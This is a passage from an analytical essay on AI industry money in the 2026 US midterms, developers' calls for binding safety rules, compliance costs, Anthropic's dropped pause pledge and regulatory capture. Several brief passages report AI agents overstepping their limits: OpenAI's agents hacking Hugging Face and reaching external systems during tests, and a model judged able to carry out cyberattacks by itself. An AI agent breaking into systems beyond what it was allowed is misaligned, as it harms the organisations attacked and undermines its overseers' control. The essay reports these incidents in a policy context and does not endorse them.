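Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) barred the group from using either donation to influence an election. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on public education while other donors' money goes to the super PACs. After July, Anthropic's share of the group's funding was probably nearer two fifths than the half of $80 million reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The group had already announced the $80 million total on 30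 June, before Anthropic's second donation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Both networks leave gaps in what they disclose. Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors but not always the firms they hire. American Mission paid $17.4 million to one new Delaware company and Think Big paid $21.3 million to another, for services ranging from consulting to ad production, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC in May that these payments hid who was doing the work. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal, and the FEC has had too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

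Koltai found that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, and the public cannot see who originally gave the money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this secrecy, but points out that Brockman gives in a "personal capacity" while OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections. Perplexity, an AI company that is not allowed to spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate entity.

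### A method from the crypto industry

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. It also supported candidates in both parties who were friendly to the industry. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that many observers credit Fairshake with the most pro-crypto Congress in history.

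The method is cheap if it works, because attacking one politician can frighten hundreds. An $8 million campaign against each of the 535 members of Congress would cost about $4.3 billion. If one defeat convinces the rest that they could be next, the industry spends only $8 million. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks the spending, said of the AI networks that one junior member would hardly affect AI legislation and that the super PACs were mostly "sending a message to other candidates".

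Campaign advertisements can send politicians a message about AI policy without voters knowing it. Leading the Future paid for an advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and for another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentions AI, Koltai found, and Public First's super PACs also changed their tone on Trump to suit the audience. These advertisements bring Culpepper's quiet politics into elections, because other politicians can look up who paid and work out why, while most viewers do not know that AI policy is involved.

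### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future set out to make an example of Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for the safe Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. His platform included independent safety testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch. The network attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* lists Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and chief executive Alex Karp among Leading the Future's own backers.

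Bores lost on 23 June. With most of the votes counted, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores had 35.

Published totals for AI money in this race range from $21.3 million to more than $27 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives the lower figure, which counts only the two main networks. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports roughly $8.2 million against Bores and $13.2 million for him, which adds up to the same total apart from rounding. Transformer's higher figure also includes two smaller super PACs that supported him.

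| Who spent | Amount | For or against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $8.2 million | Against |
| Public First | $13.2 million | For |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | For |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and others | $2.5 million | For |
| **All AI super PACs** | **$27.2 million** | **$19 million for, $8.2 million against** |

Some reports, including a syndicated one that NDTV Profit ran after the election, say that Public First spent $15 million on Bores. The NDTV Profit report takes its figure for the Public First network's overall spending from the group itself, so the extra $2 million or so may be spending that the group counts but did not report to the FEC as support for a candidate.

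AI super PACs spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, but his defeat looks less like a failure for the safety side when Lasher's other support is counted. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's money, that makes about $18 million, close to what the safety groups spent on Bores. Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler, his former boss, and from Governor Hochul, whose director of policy he had been.

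When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 per cent chance of winning and Lasher 61 per cent. The day before the vote, it gave Bores 31 per cent and Lasher 68. An April poll had Bores losing by nine points, while the May polls put the two within four points of each other, some with Bores ahead. He therefore gained ground while the network was attacking him, and the attacks brought him national news coverage as an opponent of the industry. But much of the money supporting him arrived late in the race, and other candidates were losing ground, so the figures don't show that the attacks helped him. They do make it hard to argue that he would have won without the $8 million in attacks.

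Leading the Future also gained little from Lasher's victory. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that he too had campaigned on AI safety and supported a national moratorium on data centers. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies involved, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

### The reaction to the Bores campaign

Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, which included the primary. Its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the other side's spending. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the attack on Bores that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,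 said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The example was meant to make politicians avoid the subject. It may have deterred some, and nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write, but dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against the technology industry. They included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both helped write state AI laws and had Public First's support. Rutinel made his work on Colorado's AI Act central to his campaign. Public First gave $3 million to a committee backing Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

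Sherrod Brown also won back a Senate seat in Ohio, two years after Fairshake had worked to defeat him as a warning to other politicians. He campaigned partly against data centers.

### Spending and results

Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can introduce a little-known candidate. Sledge counted $50.7 million of primary spending by the two networks, 42 per cent of it on Bores. According to UA.News, Leading the Future accounted for $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First.

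| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $27.4 million | About $23 million |
| General election | About $10 million | $1.1 million by 26 October |
| Total spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

NDTV Profit reported the totals and results just after the election. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The higher totals probably include state races and educational advertising, and no outside source has verified Public First's total.

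Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments, but Stan reports that it ended the election with just over $20 million. That balance and the $54 million or more that it spent still leave much of the $140 million unaccounted for. Brockman's withdrawn donation may explain some of the gap, and payments to staff or the nonprofit could explain more.

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 per cent, compared with Public First's 59 per cent, but a network can achieve a high rate by backing likely winners. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 per cent chance. It should expect about 41 of the 48 to win, or roughly 85 per cent, even if its money changes nothing. Leading the Future's mix of candidates was fairly similar. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from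 deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes it supporting front-runners in Louisiana and Oklahoma who already had the president's endorsement.

NDTV Profit reports that many of the 48 candidates were in safe seats, but gives no number. By 26 October, the network had spent $7.4 million on the general election, only 31 per cent of it on competitive races. Sledge found that 5 per cent of direct spending across both networks had gone to contested general elections.

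The network did badly in competitive races. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Think Big backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, who narrowly kept his seat.

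Winning candidates may not do what their donors want, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. McAdams says he wants federal guardrails. The network also backed Jay Obernolte, but he had supported preemption before the network existed.

The money may still have bought influence. A member in a safe seat may chair a committee for decades, and a donation can get a lobbyist a meeting without changing any votes. Leading the Future also has the easier task in Congress. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats won at least 54 seats, so they may need as many as six Republicans, and the industry needs to dissuade only a few of them. A better test of influence would compare later votes on AI bills by members with similar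 records and districts who did and did not receive the money.

### Data centers and the public's attention

Culpepper's theory suggests that the industry should lose influence as voters begin to care about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent said "crucial" and 33 per cent said "major". Two thirds of voters in the same poll thought AI would harm society more than help it.

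These are high numbers for a subject that hardly featured in the previous midterms. But a voter can call several issues crucial, so the question doesn't show which one decided the vote. AI does worse when pollsters ask people to rank issues. The economy was the top issue in exit polls, followed by the state of democracy, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

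The NBC question also combined two subjects that have little in common politically. A data center uses local land, water and electricity, and its neighbours worry about noise and higher bills. Frontier safety obligations concern what a model might do anywhere in the world, regardless of where the data centers are.

In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, researchers describe their August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, which helps to separate the two. Sixty-five per cent opposed a data center in their community, including 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, and that group includes people worried about jobs or chatbots as well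 as catastrophe.

Olson's theory would predict the opposition to data centers. In the earlier invented example, each American gained $2.94 a year from a safety rule. A household that expects a data center to add $20 a month to its electricity bill has $240 a year at stake, about eighty times as much. Its neighbours face the same increase and live close enough to meet. Free Press Journal counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centers in ten states, of which voters approved 40. In Wilson's terms this is interest-group politics, with residents on one side and developers on the other, so it is weak evidence about whether a diffuse public can organise over AI catastrophe.

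The national swing to the Democrats also makes it hard to tell how much AI affected the results. Almost every demographic group moved towards the party compared with 2024. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, so her support for data centers may have hurt her, but a Republican without that record would also have had a difficult year. The swing helped Public First's Democratic candidates and hurt its Republican ones. In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. That doesn't show which came first, because someone who had turned against Trump might then have turned against the data centers he was promoting.

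CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted Republican. Opposition to data centers can therefore be common in a party without losing its candidates many votes.

### Who paid for the public's side

At the national level, the money for stricter rules matched the money against them, which is more than the theory of concentrated costs would predict. But little of the money for stricter rules appears to have come from the general public. The known donors include one frontier developer, its chief executive and a crypto executive. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) also reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave Public First's bipartisan super PAC more than $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. Public First Action could have many small donors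 among those it does not name, but it would have needed 400,000 gifts of $50 to raise $20 million in ten days.

These donors are more like exceptions to Olson's theory than examples of it, since some are rich enough to act alone and Anthropic may gain if its rivals face the same duties. The employees' donations also make it harder to treat a company as a single interest. OpenAI's president financed one network while some OpenAI employees gave to the other, and colleagues' objections helped persuade him to stop.

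Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded with support from tech workers, came closer to a popular campaign, but it had less than $400,000 in the bank in mid-July. It later spent more than $1 million each against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Both lost, a better record than that of Leading the Future, which defeated only one of its targets. However, the swing to the Democrats may explain Flint's defeat.

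The public still had some influence without organising, because candidates read polls. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. In a poll of likely voters in three states, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, so there is some doubt about the exact figure, but such a reaction from voters would help explain why Leading the Future mostly stayed out of close races.

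Politicians can respond to this pressure without supporting any frontier safety obligation. A member of Congress can satisfy local voters by blocking a data center and still vote to limit how strict state safety laws can be, without many of those voters noticing. Wiener and Rutinel are more likely to keep working on the subject because they chose it before it was popular. The industry will have another chance to influence these votes in 2028, when Leading the Future says it will spend again.

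## The developers' own commitments and their calls for regulation

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for the 2026 campaign against state AI laws. On 9 September, eight weeks before the midterms, OpenAI asked Congress to make safety rules compulsory for frontier developers. Anthropic had endorsed a binding California law a year earlier. Olson expected rival firms to unite against a rule that costs all of them money. A company that asks for such a rule must expect either to pay less than its rivals or to get something in return.

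### Reasons to ask for a rule

A developer might want a binding rule for several reasons:

- It already does what the rule demands, and its rivals would have to catch up.
- One national rule would replace many state rules.
- Having complied would help it in court after an accident.
- Its staff, customers and investors would trust it more.
- Its managers think the danger is real but fear losing business if they act on it alone.

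The wish for a single rule is the easiest of these motives to document. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) told Governor Newsom that it had just announced its intention to sign the EU's code of practice, which already contained many of the duties California was considering. A company that has paid to comply with the EU code saves money if California accepts the same documents. In early 2026 OpenAI also sought protection from lawsuits by backing the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability.

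Gaining trust became a stronger motive after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though it had lobbied against the bill a year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) suggests in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the request could also help the company show regulators and investors that it takes safety seriously.

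The most cynical explanation is "raising rivals' costs", which means supporting a rule because it burdens one's competitors more than oneself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A cost that falls on a whole industry can still profit one firm in it, if the cost weakens the firm's competitors enough for it to take their customers or charge more. If complying costs the firm *C* and its rivals' difficulties bring it *G*, it gains from the rule whenever:

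*G* > *C*

In the invented example, complying costs each of the five developers $20 million. Suppose one developer expects to win $30 million of business because its rivals will struggle to comply. The rule would leave that developer $10 million better off, so it should lobby for the rule. The other four would lose at least $20 million each, and more if the $30 million comes out of their sales.

But this developer won't lobby very hard. The campaign in the example cost $5 million and changed the odds by ten percentage points, which is worth only $1 million to a firm with $10 million at stake. The firm would sign a letter or send someone to testify, and leave expensive campaigns to others. Anthropic's $40 million in donations to Public First Action does not fit that pattern. If the money raised the odds of the rules Anthropic wants by ten points, it would pay for itself only if those rules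 were worth more than $400 million to the company. That is possible for a firm of its size, but the rules would have to do much more than make rivals publish documents.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, gives the best-known account of how self-interest and principle can support the same rule. Baptists in the American South wanted the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. A politician could defend the ban in public with the Baptists' argument and accept money from the bootleggers.

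Safety researchers and worried parents are the obvious Baptists in AI, supporting a rule on moral grounds. A developer with expensive safeguards could be a bootlegger, supporting the same rule for profit. One company can be both, since its staff may believe in a rule that its finance department favors for commercial reasons. Only the bootlegger needs the rule to be expensive for competitors.

### What the duties cost

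Published estimates of the cost of frontier rules are low. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several large language models to read the RAISE Act, which then included yearly audits, and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Even the higher figure is about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at the states' $500 million threshold.

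Asking language models for estimates is a weak method. Rinehart had tried it before in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. For a California privacy rule about risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave estimates of between 400 and 580 hours of work in the first year, ChatGPT gave 90 to 250, and the official estimate was 120. But even if the highest RAISE Act figure were ten times too low, compliance would cost the smallest covered company about 1 per cent of its revenue, and a company with revenue of $20 billion about 0.03 per cent.

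The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), produced before negotiators had settled the final text, used a different method to estimate the cost of the strictest draft of the EU's duties. Its estimate was 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and Rinehart opposed the RAISE Act, so their rough agreement is more convincing than either estimate alone.

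Both estimates mostly measure the cost of paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, distinguish these administrative costs from substantive costs, which a company pays when it has to change the product itself. Substantive costs can be much larger. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality requirements add 23 per cent to the price of concrete in an American nuclear plant and 41 per cent to the price of steel.

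The closest equivalent for a frontier developer is delay. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion expects a new model to increase that by 10 per cent. A one-month delay would postpone about $167 million of sales, roughly 300 times the highest estimate of the first year's paperwork costs. The company would make some of those sales later, but customers who switched to a rival in the meantime might not come back.

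| Duty | What the developer pays for | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework and model reports | Staff time | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |
| Independent audit | Fees, staff time and the risk of a bad report | No reliable estimate yet |
| Monitoring and security during training | Engineers, computing power and slower research | Large, but developers publish no figures |
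| Delay or a ban on release | Postponed and lost sales | Possibly more than $100 million a month |
| Liability for catastrophes | Damages after an accident | No limit unless the law sets one |

OpenAI has given some idea of the monitoring and security costs. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed substantial computing power.

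A duty that costs half a million dollars gives nobody much of an advantage over Google, so the cynical explanation, that developers want to raise their rivals' costs, is a poor one for Anthropic's support of SB 53. It better explains OpenAI's request to California in August 2026 that the law require monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity. Those duties are expensive, and OpenAI had just paid for both. A rival that had not would have to pay most of what OpenAI had already spent.

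Compliance work may also become cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to run evaluations, write transparency reports and monitor for incidents. They propose that legislators pass some rules now but let them take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. That would help small firms most, because large ones can already afford lawyers. It would do much less to reduce delays and would not reduce liability.

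### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer that thinks the danger is real could take precautions without waiting for a law, and Anthropic tried to commit itself to doing so. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

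An invented example shows why such a pledge is hard to keep. Two developers each have a model with a safety problem. Pausing to fix it costs a developer $100 million if its rival pauses too. If the rival doesn't pause, the cost rises to $300 million, and the rival gains $200 million from new customers. Every pause also saves each company $80 million in expected losses from accidents, such as lawsuits and customers who stop trusting AI.

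| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | Gains $60 million | Loses $220 million |
| Developer carries on | Gains $280 million | No change |

Both companies would be better off if both paused than if neither did. But whatever its rival does, each developer is $220 million better off continuing than pausing, so neither pauses. This is a collective action problem within the industry. Olson's remark that small groups can often reach a deal is only partly reassuring, because each company would have to trust the others not to train in secret.

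A law could solve the problem by punishing a company that carries on, but only if the expected penalty is more than $220 million. The American states' $1 million fines are too small. The EU's maximum fine, $600 million for a company with turnover of $20 billion, would be enough if the chance of paying it were above 37 per cent. The argument for a common binding rule therefore supports only a rule with large penalties, which no American state has enacted.

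SB 53, which was already in force in February, did not require Anthropic to keep its pledge either. Under the law, a developer that weakens its framework only has to publish its reason, and competition is an acceptable reason.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) makes a more formal case for common rules. In its model, one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use, and each decides how much to invest in safety and performance. A weak standard that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe. A suitable standard for both works as a commitment and can make the product both safer and better than it would be without regulation. The model supports the idea that a binding rule lets firms trust each other's investment, but it has little bearing on rivals racing to release first, because its two companies are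 a supplier and its customer.

Developers do sometimes pause when no law requires it. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some internal work on its Astra model until it had better security controls, after warning that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. This is consistent with the invented example, in which a developer gains from pausing, even if its rival does not, when it expects its own pause to spare it more than $300 million in losses. A company whose agents have just broken into another company's computers could easily expect losses on that scale.

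Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence that a company won't promise to accept a long disadvantage, but it does not show that voluntary restraint never happens. It is only one decision by one company, and a developer that just wanted more freedom to release models would cite competition too.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

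The accord has an advantage over Anthropic's old pledge because the rivals signed it together, so each can at least tell its board that the others have made the same promise. But a company that breaks the promise risks only a damaged reputation and the president's displeasure. In the invented example, those consequences would have to cost the company $220 million to change its decision.

The promise of an external auditor is the most interesting part of the accord, because Google and Meta belong to a trade association that opposed Illinois's compulsory audit that spring. The accord's audit is less of a burden than Illinois's because a company can quietly ask its auditor to do less without being sued. The accord could still make audit laws easier to pass later, since a company that already pays an auditor has less reason to fight a requirement to have one.

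### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in September

OpenAI published its request to Congress twenty days before it signed the accord. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI systems were beginning to speed up AI research and that this required "more than voluntary commitments". Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the request to the incidents in which developers' agents had reached external systems during tests.

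Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, and to require:

- common tests of frontier models and independent assessment of them;
- stronger cybersecurity;
- clear rules for reporting incidents;
- shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself without human help.

He also wanted developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent. If a model under development broke through another organisation's security and reached that organisation's protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify the organisation promptly in writing. The state laws would not have required such a notice after the Hugging Face attack, because they concern reports to the state.

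Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Neither company committed to slowing down alone. This fits the invented example, because an evaluator costs a company about the same whatever its rivals do, while the cost of a slowdown depends almost entirely on them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, which makes a voluntary one harder to arrange.

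Rivals that agree to slow down could also break antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from restricting output together. A statute could exempt them or set the pace of development itself. Lehane asked governments to develop shared standards for "when and how development should slow or stop", but he did not propose a threshold or a penalty.

### Comparing the requests with the record

Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI did support it in 2026, but in August 2025 the company published its letter to Newsom with a warning about a "patchwork" of state rules. It also asked readers to imagine the space race if similar rules had slowed California's aerospace companies. Lehane now writes that states should keep acting until Congress does, and that harmonising their laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

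He also endorsed four California bills, including the two on auditors. The legislature had already passed all four, and Newsom signed both auditor bills the same day. A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a bill at that stage, and the endorsement can hardly change the text. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to support some of the bills and said it had reconsidered because models had recently become much more capable.

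That explanation is plausible. The summer's incidents involved OpenAI's own agents, and the company had asked for specific, costly additions to SB 53 in August, before anyone required them. Its requests also became more demanding during the year. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on what the state laws had in common. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane presented those laws as steps towards a common baseline. By September he wanted Congress to legislate within months. OpenAI had backed a liability shield in early 2026, but the September post does not ask for protection from lawsuits.

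Lobbying records are of limited help in determining which rules developers support. American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take or what wording they suggest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Those figures show that companies cared about the outcome, but not which outcome they wanted, since a developer could spend the same amount asking Congress for a strict verifier or asking it to remove one.

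The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks the companies' conduct over SB 1047 in 2024 revealed more than their statements did. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes an industry that first favoured oversight relying on its own expertise, then fought hard against a narrow bill. OpenAI's 2026 requests for regulation can be compared with its conduct in the same way when the new Congress considers the FRONTIER Act, whose licensed verifiers and emergency orders would cost OpenAI far more than a transparency report does.

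### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Some critics think developers ask for regulation to keep smaller competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming start-ups. Marc Andreessen had already applied Yandle's phrase to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his account, the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted government protection from new companies and open-source software. Andreessen's firm invests in many of those new companies, and Wei and colleagues cite him and the firm as examples of accusers whose claims of capture seem to serve their own interests. His interests are a reason to be suspicious of his claim, but it could still be right.

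The thresholds count heavily against the charge that incumbents sought regulation to burden small rivals. According to an analysis by California State Assembly staff, legislators added a revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and they later raised it fivefold. Incumbents with that aim would have wanted a lower threshold. The trade associations complained about the exemption, but without success.

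Lehane asked for similar limits. He wanted federal requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and wrote that the requirements should not become a way of regulating open models. Cheap open models are among the competitors OpenAI would most want to burden if it were seeking protection from smaller firms.

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies by making newer ones pay for staff, technology and committees. He was describing a future in which the rules apply to more companies. The best reason to expect this is Ball's warning that fixed compute thresholds will eventually cover less advanced firms.

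A revenue threshold greatly reduces this problem, because a company has to pass both thresholds. But a start-up whose $50 million revenue tripled every year would pass $500 million in just over two years. By then it could afford the $500,000 of paperwork Rinehart estimates, but perhaps not a year of monitoring on OpenAI's scale.

The charge is more convincing when applied to competition among the large companies. Bullock described xAI's safety framework as cursory, so a strict rule on monitoring would probably cost xAI more than OpenAI. But a safety rule is supposed to make a careless company spend as much as a careful one. If the safeguards are worth having, it matters little to the public that OpenAI also profits from them.

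### Dean Ball's version

Ball makes a more careful argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay about SB 1047 written when the bill would still have created a Frontier Model Division. He expects groups outside the AI industry to capture a regulator of AI models.

He assumes that AI will threaten the income of well-organised groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to political pressure from such groups. In his scenario, a state creates an agency to prevent catastrophes and none occurs. Its staff have little to do and want to prove their value. Parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' union asks legislators to act. The agency has no power over education, but it regulates the models the parents use. It can demand records, question a developer's safety documents or encourage a lawsuit,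 and legislators may reward it with more staff and wider powers.

Exempting small firms does not answer this argument, because an agency that restricts a frontier model affects every school, clinic and start-up that uses it, whether or not the law applies to them. The agency's powers matter more. Under the draft Ball criticised, the division could have lowered the compute threshold for adapted models at any time. Legislators later removed the division from the bill. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are now the strongest support for Ball's worry, although the government could use them only against catastrophic risk.

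One reader commented on the essay that refusing to regulate might produce a worse result, because after a scandal, politicians with no agency to turn to would write a new law in a panic, under pressure from the same groups. Neither prediction has been tested much, since New York's office has only just begun to hire.

### The charge that safety talk avoids oversight

Yew and Judge (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that companies use safety techniques to weaken or redirect the law. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing companies designed software to get around copyright law. A company uses "mechanisms of avoidance" when it arranges its technology so that an existing law does not apply or is hard to enforce, and "mechanisms of change" when it influences the next law.

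Google's response to an early draft of the EU's AI Act is an example of avoidance. Google wrote that prioritizing privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets. These technologies may well protect users, but they would also have kept regulators from seeing the data.

Yew and Judge treat evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, as a mechanism of change. Companies run most of the tests and can point out that the science is young. Amodei wrote in 2024 that this was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Legislators who accept the argument tend to leave the standards to the companies, which promise certain precautions if a test shows a certain danger. Yew and Judge claim only that evaluations also have this political use, not that they fail to protect anyone.

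The thresholds do not refute this charge, because exempting small firms does little harm to a large developer and removes a reason for the public to oppose the law. The relevant question is who decides what a covered company must do. SB 53 and the Illinois audit both fit the charge, because they hold a developer to a framework it writes itself. The EU's code fits it less well, because independent experts wrote it.

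As written, OpenAI's request for common tests with independent assessors is also hard to reconcile with Yew and Judge's argument. In a 2023 submission that they quote, the company called evaluation practices "nascent" and asked the government to help them mature. If Congress grants the request but lets the developers write the tests, Yew and Judge's argument will look right. Lehane plans to begin with voluntary standards agreed among the developers, which he hopes will inform federal policy.

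### How companies exert influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 to find out how capture would work in practice. The interviewees were AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The study counted a policy as captured only if it harmed the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so successful lobbying by a company for a good rule would not count as capture.

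| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Few shared Andreessen's worry about rules so strict that they protect incumbents. Most also thought that American AI policy was not yet captured. The sample is small, and the researchers showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the main fights over state laws, but those fights mostly went as the interviewees feared, with companies and their trade associations asking for fewer duties and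 lower fines.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies influence officials by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

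That is evidence only against capture through public comments. Companies may still influence officials in private, as in the talks that led to the cuts to SB 53, and a company with good access has less need to write a well-documented comment.

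## Enforcement and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

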